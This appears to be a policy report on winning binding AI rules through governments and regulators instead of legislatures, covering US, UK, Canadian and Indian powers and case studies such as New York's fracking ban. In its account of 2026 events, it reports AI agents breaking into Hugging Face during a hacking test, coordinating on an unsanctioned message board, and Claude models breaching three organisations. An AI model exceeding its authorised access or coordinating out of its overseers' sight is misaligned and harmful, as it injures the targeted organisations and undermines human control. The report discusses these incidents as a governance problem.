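# Campaigning for Binding AI Rules Through Governments Rather Than Legislatures

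## What the campaigns want and where legislatures have stalled

Civil society groups that want legal limits on artificial intelligence (AI) usually ask a legislature to pass a statute. Some have turned instead to the executive (presidents, prime ministers, ministers, regulators and diplomats). These groups want a binding rule, meaning a legal duty on developers that some authority can enforce with a sanction. Whether a campaign can get such a rule from the executive while the legislature does nothing varies by country, partly because executives differ in their powers and in how much control they have over legislation.

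Campaigners are often offered voluntary commitments, which no authority can enforce as law even if a government negotiated them. In September 2026, the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders recalled three of them in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Meta had said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their technology advanced beyond their ability to operate it safely. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to "pause the scaling" of its models in similar circumstances. Because the promise was its own, Anthropic was free to loosen it, and did so in February 2026. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development".

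### Rules on development and rules on use

Most of these campaigns concern frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Rules on development apply to the company that trains the model and can cover training, testing before release, security and reporting. Rules on use apply to whoever deploys a system, such as an employer who uses one to screen job applications. Existing law applies more easily to use than to development. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) points out that British businesses that deploy AI must already comply with data protection, equality and consumer law.

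Lawmakers need a way to distinguish frontier models from ordinary ones before anyone knows what the models can do. Many bills therefore set a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ arithmetic operations used in training. Artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that would surpass humans at most cognitive tasks, is harder to define. Campaigners worry in particular about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors with little or no human involvement, because it could quickly lead to superintelligence.

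Events in the summer of 2026 made the case for development rules much more concrete. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on a computer without step-by-step instruction) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test of their hacking skills. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) puts the number of attackers at over a thousand. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported a lower figure in its August 2026 *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*: about 1,200 agents traded messages on an unsanctioned board, but only about 700 joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity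 tests". All these breaches happened during tests, so a rule that covered only customers' use would not have applied to them. In September ten members of the US House of Representatives, from both parties, cited such escapes when they urged their leaders to fast-track pending AI bills, as ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports.

### The demands

Incident reporting is the least demanding proposal for developers, who would have to tell an authority when something goes wrong. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, would require prompt reports of lost control over autonomous agents, dangerous cyber capabilities, failed safeguards and unsafe recursive self-improvement, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). National Law Review's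 *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) notes that House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier companies to report incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detection. A company that ignored this request would not break any reporting statute.

The dispute over mandatory testing is about who should examine models for dangerous abilities. Cantwell wants independent audits before release, against standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would give the job to the Department of Energy. According to the summary in LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, their bill, S. 2938, covers models above 10²⁶ operations and would require the department to start an evaluation programme within 90 days of enactment and send Congress a plan for a permanent framework within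 360 days.

Licensing goes further than reporting or testing rules, which let a company release its model once it has met their requirements. A company that needs a licence must wait for permission, so an official can keep its model off the market by doing nothing. This helps explain the resistance to licensing. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release, the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reports. Some legislators prefer a reserve power. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's work on a finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Both would be enabling laws, which let the executive impose further binding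 rules or orders on stated matters.

A pause stops the development of advanced models until some condition is met, usually that a regulator with safety rules is in place. A ban on superintelligence has no end date. It also most needs a precise definition, because a vague criminal ban leaves engineers unsure whether their work is lawful, whereas a vague reporting rule produces some unnecessary paperwork.

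Two kinds of group press these demands. The campaigns PauseAI and ControlAI start from loss of control, the possibility that people could no longer correct or shut down a very capable system. Some people in the industry share this fear. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, as saying that the most likely outcome of the present course is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, is much more guarded. It wrote in November 2026 that it was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

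Other groups, such as the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American civil liberties group, start from human rights. Their concerns are privacy, discrimination, surveillance, and redress for people harmed by automated decisions. Much of what EPIC asks for would please the first camp too. When Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, EPIC objected that the new text removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The two camps can agree on tests, outside scrutiny and disclosure of failures. They have less reason to agree on a pause or a ban, since neither would help someone whom a present-day system has wrongly refused a benefit. Similarly, the first camp has less to gain from a rule on fair hiring software, which would not slow the training of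 frontier models.

### Britain and Canada

Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Within weeks, ministers softened the promise. In the first King's Speech, the address in which the monarch reads out the government's legislative programme, they undertook only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). They planned a short bill for autumn 2024 that would have made developers share frontier models with AISI. According to Computing's *IT Essentials*, they delayed it, then early in 2025 delayed it again until the summer, by which time a Labour source was describing it as "properly in the background". On 3 December 2025 the technology minister told lawmakers that she expected no overarching AI bill in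 the next session (Hersey, 2025, *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill*). The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 announced 37 bills, but the law firm Osborne Clarke found no plan for further AI regulation in it (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026).

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and has talked about the danger of AI far more than he has legislated on it. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law with stronger independent oversight. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back MP Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, and that the government said this was not the right approach. By October, the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go, according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the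 world on frontier AI safety*. On 30 November, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the panel of committee chairs that questions the prime minister, that the world was near a dangerous tipping point. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI and a plan for an international agreement in 2027, but only asked companies to be "transparent and responsible" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). When asked about an AI bill, he put common international principles first, and Business Quarter found no timetable for a bill.

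In Britain, committees and backbenchers asked for AI legislation, but ministers held it back. A government with a majority in the House of Commons largely decides which bills get debating time, so a bill that ministers do not want seldom becomes law. A campaign that lobbies British ministers is therefore not bypassing Parliament, because ministers would have to introduce the bill.

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. The act would have put duties on those who build or run "high-impact" AI systems, and its first draft left the government to define those systems by regulation. The bill was still before a House of Commons committee on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and all unfinished government bills, including C-27. Australia's government dropped a plan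 for mandatory AI guardrails.

Legislatures have agreed to restrict some uses of AI where the harm is plain, but there is no comparable consensus on how a company may train a model. Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 criminalises making or supplying a tool for generating images of child sexual abuse, and it lets the secretary of state regulate AI services that help people commit certain online offences. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes.

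### Congress before and after the midterms

Members of both chambers of the US Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Congress has passed no statute on frontier models.

The most sweeping proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced H.R. 10538 a day later. The House version, as The Standard describes it, covers systems whose training takes at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that a new Secretary of Artificial Intelligence would revise each year. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one not yet on the market, until a new Department of Artificial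 Intelligence was fully staffed and had its safety rules in place. Because the executive branch would do the hiring and write the rules, a president who disliked the department would have some say over how long this pause lasted. After the pause, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison.

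The definition of superintelligence changed while Sanders and Casar worked on the bill. Their early one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. A lawyer might have argued that this included products already on sale. The later wording, quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, requires an AI to exceed human performance "across most domains" or to have the means to destroy or disempower humanity. Crowell & Moring describe the definition differently, as a set of abilities that includes speeding up AI research, entering secured systems without authorisation and continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down. The difference matters a good deal for enforcement, because an inspector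 can test whether a model resists shutdown, but people could easily disagree about which domains count towards "most domains".

The bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, but Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports a Democratic majority of at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. AI was part of the reason. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. From January 2027 Democrats will run the committees, set the hearings and be able to subpoena company executives.

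Democrats will not be able to legislate alone. *A Political Shakeup* (2026), by the law firm Akin, explains that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and that overriding a presidential veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. On the seat counts above, Democrats are four votes short of 60, eleven short of 67 and about thirty short of 290. The administration also opposes binding safety mandates, and Democrats disagree among themselves. Scott Peters, a moderate Democrat from California, called the discussion so far "pretty populist, pretty devoid of fact" (quoted in Bracy, *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, 2026). Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would cut into their jurisdictions.

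The FRONTIER Act has the bipartisan sponsors a bill needs to reach 60 votes in the Senate. Since the election, Trahan has been reworking it to expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties on recursive self-improvement. Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, the bill's Republican author, who has not signed on to the changes. Losing him would make the stronger bill harder to pass in the Senate, though easier to pass in the House. The midterms have given campaigners hearings and a friendlier agenda, but a federal frontier statute before Trump leaves office in January 2029 would still need either his signature or many Republican votes to override his veto.

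### Where legislatures have acted

Not every legislature has stalled. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and providers of general-purpose models have had duties under it since August 2025. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" have heavier duties, including to evaluate their models and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission writes much of the detail.

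American states have also passed AI laws. California's frontier law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. National Law Review says the laws of these two states, along with those of Illinois, Colorado and Texas, will probably continue to set the baseline for companies' compliance. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) gives an industry count in which state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

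Executives have helped some of these state measures and hindered others. Newsom signed an order in September 2026 to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies. In Utah, a bill from the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent, but on 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the senate.

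## What a government can order without a new law

Before approaching a minister or president, a campaigner needs to know whether that person already has the legal power to do what the campaign wants. Governments issue many documents that look like orders but have no legal force. A measure binds a developer only if it meets four conditions. It must have a legal basis, normally a statute. It must put a definite duty on the developer, so that a lawyer could say whether a given act breaks it. A breach must carry a sanction, and some authority must have the powers, staff and information to apply that sanction.

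Burnham's request of 30 November 2026 that AI companies be transparent fails every part of the test. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he also offered them AISI's help in evaluating their models. A company could decline both the request and the offer without breaking any law. A regulator's involvement doesn't necessarily make an arrangement binding either. After Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in Britain that month, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, got the company to agree to monitoring and reporting. Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) describes the arrangement as voluntary. The regulator can still fine Meta for breaking data protection law, but presumably not for leaving the arrangement.

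### American powers

A US president can instruct federal agencies by executive order, but the order binds companies only where a statute gives that power. Such statutes are common. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) explains that Congress has long delegated much of its lawmaking to agencies, which turn broad statutes into specific rules. None of those statutes was written to regulate frontier model training, so a campaigner has to look for one written for another purpose that also covers it.

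The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president demand information from companies, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. President Biden's 2023 AI order used this power to make developers of the largest models report their training runs and safety tests. A reporting regulation under the Act could pass the whole test, since officials can specify the reports, a wilful refusal carries up to a year in prison or a $10,000 fine, and the Commerce Department already runs compulsory industry surveys. But an official who read an alarming report would need some other power to stop the training run. Other parts of the Act let the president give defence orders priority and allocate scarce materials. A bold lawyer might argue that the government could use them to direct chips away from a developer, though Congress wrote them to get things made. Most of the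 Act, including the information power, lapses unless Congress keeps renewing it.

Export controls carry much heavier penalties, up to 20 years in prison and $1 million for a criminal violation. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before anyone sends listed goods, software or technology abroad. It has used this power mainly on advanced chips. In January 2025 it extended the controls to the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Export controls can slow a foreign developer that needs American chips and stop an American company from sending its weights overseas, but they do not apply to a company that trains a model in Texas and sells access to Americans.

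Enforcement is a weakness here too. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the bureau in charge of export controls has never had enough money to do the job properly and uses outdated computer systems, although the controls have often had support from both parties. The first three parts of the test are therefore secure, but the fourth is doubtful.

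Emergency economic powers are broader on paper. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared a national emergency block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. The emergency must involve a threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States, so the Act is poorly suited to regulating an American company's own training run. It is better suited to regulating foreign customers, and in 2024 the Commerce Department proposed using it to require American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large model. In February 2026 the Supreme Court rejected a power that presidents had claimed under the Act, ruling six to three that it does not authorise tariffs.

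The government is also a large customer, and it can refuse to buy from a developer that will not accept its conditions. A contract could require independent tests, prompt notice of incidents or better protection of model weights. A developer that broke the terms could lose the contract, be excluded from future ones or owe damages for false statements. But a developer can avoid these obligations by not selling to the government. Courts have also been wary of presidents who use contracts to pursue wider policies. Several federal appeals courts refused to let Biden enforce a rule that contractors' staff be vaccinated against Covid-19, because it had too little to do with economical purchasing.

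Agencies ordinarily use rulemaking to bind companies that neither sell to the government nor export. The agency publishes a proposed rule, invites public comment, and must consider the comments before it issues a final version. This gives campaigners a formal way to influence the rule, but the agency can only issue rules that existing law authorizes. For example, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers about safety, but it would have far more trouble finding authority to license training runs.

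### How the courts have narrowed these powers

Two lines of Supreme Court decisions make a new use of an old statute risky. One is the major-questions doctrine, which the Court set out most fully in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). It requires "clear congressional authorization" before an agency decides a matter of vast economic and political significance. The Environmental Protection Agency had read the general phrase "best system of emission reduction" as letting it move electricity generation away from coal, and the Court disagreed. A rule that halted the training of frontier models would affect hundreds of billions of dollars of investment and decide a question that Congress is openly debating, so a court would very probably treat it as a major question.

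*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) applies to smaller rules as well. For forty years, under Chevron deference, courts had accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright*, and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. The statute in that case was unclear about whether herring boats had to pay for the federal observers they carried. An agency that told developers to pay for outside auditors, under a statute that did not mention auditors, could face a similar challenge.

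Both decisions affect some powers more than others. The Court accepted in *Loper Bright* that Congress can expressly give an agency discretion, in which case judges check only that the agency has stayed within the limits. The export control statute gives such discretion, and it exempts the department from the usual comment procedure and most grounds for a lawsuit. A narrow demand for information under the Defense Production Act would probably be fairly safe too, at least if officials could tie it to national defence. But the powers most likely to survive a court challenge would not let an official stop a dangerous model.

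Anthropic has shared with members of Congress a draft bill that would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model, which would rule out some creative uses of existing law.

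### What British ministers can do

In 1610 James I asked his judges whether he could use proclamations to ban new building in London and the making of starch from wheat. They answered, in the *Case of Proclamations* (1611), that the king could not create a new offence in this way. Ministers now exercise most of the Crown's remaining prerogative powers, under the same limit. They can sign treaties, send troops abroad and set up an institute to study AI, but they cannot make it an offence to refuse that institute access to a model.

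AISI is therefore a research body that cannot compel companies to do anything. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee AISI access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when its assessment differs from the company's. The ten gaps it listed included the lack of statutory access to models, mandatory incident reporting and any power to restrict or halt deployment. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that peers had called in September for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems.

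Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can already make emergency regulations with the force of an Act of Parliament when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. They must show that the need is urgent and that existing law may not be enough. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days even with approval, though ministers can then make new ones. Any offence they create can carry at most three months in prison. This power might be enough to switch off a system during an attack, but it would be a very strange basis for supervising AI companies year after year. Ministers chose not to use the Act even in the Covid-19 pandemic.

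Ministers who want lasting rules need secondary legislation, which they make under an enabling law. Parliament can normally accept or reject such a measure but not amend it, and the Commons has not rejected one since 1979. So where a suitable enabling law exists, persuading one minister may be enough. The courts are a more serious obstacle than Parliament. In 2023 the Home Secretary used secondary legislation to redefine "serious disruption" by protesters as anything "more than minor", after the House of Lords had rejected the same wording in a bill. Liberty, a civil liberties group, sued and won, because the enabling law was about serious disruption and did not let a minister cover anything less. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 has a similar limit. It gives ministers power over AI services that assist online offences, and they could hardly stretch that power to cover the training of models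 in general.

Several older laws could reach an AI developer for some other reason.

| Law | What brings a developer within it | What the state can require | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act 2023 | Running a search service, or one where users share content | Risk assessments and safeguards against illegal content | £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
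| Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 | Running an essential service, or a cloud, search or marketplace service | Security measures and incident reports | £17 million |
| Export Control Act 2002 | Sending controlled goods, software or technology abroad | A licence before the transfer | Ten years in prison |
| National Security and Investment Act 2021 | A deal that gives someone control of a company or asset | Conditions on the deal, or its cancellation | Five years in prison; 5 per cent of worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is greater |

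Each of these can pass the four-part test on its own subject, but training a powerful model does not trigger any of them. Ministers can sometimes widen the trigger. In 2024 they added quantum computers and some chip technology to the export control list by secondary legislation, and they could in principle add model weights. The investment law covers licences as well as takeovers, but ministers can use it only when there is a deal. In 2022 they used it to stop the University of Manchester licensing its vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company.

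The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would expand the 2018 regulations, comes closest to a new power over developers. On 1 December 2026 IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still called it "upcoming", so it was probably not yet law. It would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Twelve regulators enforce the existing regulations, according to the UK government's *Summary of the Bill*, and the technology secretary would be able to instruct them and the organisations they oversee. *Updating the UK's cyber security regulations*, from the trade body ADS, mentions instructions to isolate high-risk systems that support essential services.

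The bill could cover developers in more than one way. Foot Anstey's *Cyber Security & Resilience Bill* puts the threshold for data centres at one megawatt of computing equipment, or ten if the centre serves only its owner's business. Any British site that trained a frontier model would easily exceed that. But the duties are to keep the site secure and running, regardless of what the model can do. Regulators could also designate a company as a critical supplier if disruption to it would seriously affect the economy or daily life. Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* reports that the government's examples are firms that supply diagnostics to the health service or chemicals to water companies.

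On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI, and observers disagree about how far it goes. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and order them to test their models, with sanctions for refusal. On her reading, a developer could count as a critical supplier merely because an energy company uses its model. Jack Miller, the chief technology officer of an AI security company, thinks the clause does too little. Miller's *Cyber security* describes a power to gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When an MP asked what this would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her with an example. Reporting near misses would remain voluntary, although the government had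 said on 12 October that it would look at how to identify and report them, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026).

Much of this disagreement may be about rules that ministers have yet to write. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* notes that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will follow the amendment. If the bill passes, it will provide the legal basis for the duty, and the secondary legislation will set the details. Campaigners could then ask a minister to include near misses or require tests before release.

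### India's permission rule

In March 2024, India's government tried to regulate AI models without a new law. The month before, a user had asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and a minister had said the answer broke India's internet rules. In an advisory to platforms on 1 March, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology said that anyone offering an "under-testing" or unreliable AI model to Indian users must first get the government's "explicit permission" and must label the model's output as possibly unreliable. The ministry gave platforms 15 days to report what they had done.

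The advisory does badly on the four-part test. The ministry based it on the Information Technology Act 2000 and rules made under that Act in 2021, which require platforms to take care over what their users post. Neither requires permission to release software. The duty was also vague, because the ministry did not define "under-testing" and every model makes mistakes. The ministry warned of prosecution, and a platform that breaks the 2021 rules can lose its legal protection from liability for users' posts. But these penalties apply to breaches of the Act and the rules, so a company that ignored only the permission requirement could have argued that it had broken neither. No office existed to receive or decide applications.

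Within days, founders and investors complained that start-ups could not wait for officials to approve each model. On 4 March the minister of state, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said the advisory was aimed at large platforms and that start-ups did not need permission. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement and the 15-day report. Platforms were still to label unreliable models and to mark synthetic media so that people could trace it.

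The ministry needed nobody's consent to issue the permission rule or to drop it. A rule with a proper legal basis might have taken longer to write, but to remove it companies would have had to lobby for a formal amendment or go to court. The advisory may have made some large platforms more careful for a fortnight, but it failed as a way of getting a binding rule.

### Is it right to go round the legislature?

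The democratic objection is that decisions about AI involve choosing between people's interests, which voters elect legislators to do. Ball, who later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, calls this weighing of interests "fundamentally *political*" and says it belongs to legislatures, not bureaucracies. Smith makes a similar complaint about the British cyber clause, which the government introduced at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament perhaps a single day to examine it. Political scientists have linked presidents' growing use of orders and agency rules to gridlock in Congress, and Tran and colleagues regard this growing use as an erosion of checks and balances.

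The usual reply, that legislatures granted these powers and can take them back, is true but weaker than it seems. The Congress that passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 did not consider AI, and a majority today that objected to a president's use of the Act would probably have to override his veto. (It could also let the Act lapse, but that would end the Act's other powers too.) In Britain a simple majority can repeal an enabling law, but the ministers using the law usually control that majority. The reply is stronger where the legislature granted the power recently and for a similar purpose, as with export controls on advanced technology. It is very weak for India's advisory, because Parliament had not granted the power at all.

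Rulemaking is in some respects more open than legislation, because anyone can comment and the agency must consider the comments. Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI dockets, including requests for information as well as proposed rules. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. This somewhat eases the concern that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. But the study measured what people submitted, and earlier research it reviews suggests that well-resourced businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Mass campaigns of identical comments have little measurable effect, so a group may do better with one good technical submission than with ten thousand signatures.

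Executive measures are also easy to undo. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, with no vote in Congress. Repealing a statute takes a legislative majority, and in Washington usually much more than that. Campaigners who believe that dangerous systems are a year or two away may reasonably accept a rule that lasts only as long as the current president, but those who expect the problem to last for decades have less reason to accept one.

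Ball's other objection comes from public-choice economics, which studies regulators as people with incentives of their own. He argues that regulated companies often end up shaping the rules, even without corruption, because officials depend on them for technical knowledge. He is at least as worried about teachers, doctors, lawyers, bankers and media companies, whose incomes AI threatens and who are among the most powerful interest groups in American politics. A central AI regulator would give them one place to lobby for rules that slow the technology or protect their jobs, for example by requiring a licensed professional to check an AI's work.

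The argument is good against a regulator with broad powers over what AI products may do, but much weaker against a duty to report escaped agents, which gives lawyers and doctors nothing to lobby for. The same groups also lobby legislatures already. Ball accepts that any regulation carries these risks, but thinks they are worse when an agency regulates a technology with so many uses. He would rather have politicians face such conflicts openly than leave them to a supposedly technical body. His alternative, which would also need a statute, is for private bodies authorised by government to certify developers who volunteer, in return for protection from lawsuits over what customers do with their models.

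## Choosing whom to lobby: lessons from fracking, genetically modified crops and net neutrality

A campaigner who has found a usable legal power still has to decide whom to ask to use it. Political scientists call this venue shopping, a term that Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones popularised in the early 1990s. A venue is any institution with the authority to decide an issue, and a group that is losing in one can try another. To do so, it often has to describe the issue differently. A few officials and companies can settle a policy among themselves while people regard it as a technical matter, but officials in other institutions will want a say once it looks like a threat to public health. Baumgartner and Jones give the example of tobacco, where most of the action against the American industry grew out of the legal theories of one state official, the attorney general of Mississippi. Other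 states copied him, and the companies agreed to a settlement that cost them hundreds of billions of dollars.

Within the executive, campaigners have four main kinds of decision-maker to choose from.

| Decision-maker | Legal power | Exposure to public pressure | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of government | Often has to act through ministers or agencies that hold the power | High, because voters and reporters can blame one well-known person | A successor can withdraw an instruction in a day |
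| Minister or department head | Often holds the statutory power to permit, refuse or make rules | Moderate; the head of government can usually overrule or dismiss them | A successor can reverse course, though often only after a formal procedure |
| Independent agency | Makes binding rules within its statute | Lower, since members serve fixed terms and do not face voters | A new majority can repeal a rule after public comment, and a court can strike it down |
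| Council of ministers from several countries | Adopts binding measures by vote; a minority can often block one | Each minister answers to voters at home, and nobody answers for the whole | Hard to undo a decision, but a blockade can end when a few members change sides |

The person the public can most easily embarrass often lacks the legal power to act. Campaigners can work around this if that person controls or influences whoever has the power, as a governor does with the commissioners he appoints.

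The four cases below test this comparison. All four are famous, three of them partly because campaigners won something, so they cannot show how often such campaigns succeed. Estimating the success rate would require counting forgotten failures too, as larger studies of lobbying try to do.

### New York's ban on fracking

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, extracts gas by pumping water, sand and chemicals into shale at high pressure. By 2008 companies wanted to frack the Marcellus Shale under southern New York, but they needed permits from the state's Department of Environmental Conservation. That July Governor David Paterson had the department update its environmental review for such permits, and the department issued none while the review went on. Ida Dokk Smith (2020), in *Ban or Regulate?*, calls this a near miss for the industry. From then on fracking's opponents were defending the status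 quo, and local groups had time to organise.

The legislature achieved much less. It passed a temporary moratorium in 2010, which Paterson vetoed. But he ordered a new draft of the review, which delayed horizontal wells until at least the following summer, as state senator Thomas Duane explained in *Moving Forward in the Fight Against Fracking* (2010). The lower house voted for another moratorium in 2011, but the Senate took no action on it, according to the New York State Assembly's *Assembly Votes to Enact Fracking Moratorium* (2013). The Assembly tried again in 2013, and that bill never became law either.

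In March 2011 the environmental group Food & Water Watch called for a complete ban on fracking. Its *People Power vs. Fracking* explains that it targeted Andrew Cuomo, who had become governor of New York two months earlier, because his larger political ambitions gave it a way to put pressure on him. Eric Weltman describes the campaign from the inside in *How New York Activists Banned Fracking*. The coalition, which grew to more than 250 organisations, paid little attention to legislation. Its members turned up wherever Cuomo appeared in public, including the polling station where he voted, and he started cancelling events. They replied "Not one well!" when his administration suggested a few pilot projects in the south of the state.

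The oil and gas industry had far more money than fracking's opponents. CITY Magazine's *That's a lot of fracking money* reports a count of lobbying and donations between 2007 and July 2013 by Common Cause, a group that tracks political spending. Companies and groups with an interest in fracking outspent its opponents nine to one, though much of that money may have gone on other issues. In a narrower count, companies with a direct interest outspent environmental groups four to one.

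In 2012 Joe Martens, who ran the environment department, asked the state's health department to examine the evidence. Its acting head, Howard Zucker, gave his answer at a cabinet meeting on 17 December 2014, six weeks after Cuomo's re-election. His report found that it would take years of research to know how large the risk was, and that fracking should not go ahead in the meantime, according to the New York State Department of Environmental Conservation's *New York State Department of Health Completes Review of High-volume Hydraulic Fracturing* (2014). A critic in National Law Review's *New York State Formally Adopts Ban on Fracking* complained of "somewhat vague assertions of unquantified public health risk". That was a fair description, but the companies needed the state's permission, so the state could refuse because of doubts about safety, without proving that fracking was dangerous.

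Martens issued the legally binding ban on 29 June 2015, after more than 260,000 public comments (Babst Calland's *New York Formally Bans High-Volume Hydraulic Fracturing to Develop Marcellus Shale*). This regulatory decision kept drillers out for almost five years, until a friendlier legislature, with Democrats now in control of the state Senate, could put the ban into statute. State senator Jen Metzger introduced a bill in December 2019 to give the ban "the permanence of law" (New York State Senate's *Senator Metzger Introduces Legislation to Codify New York's Fracking Ban*, 2019), and Cuomo signed a statutory ban as part of the budget in April 2020.

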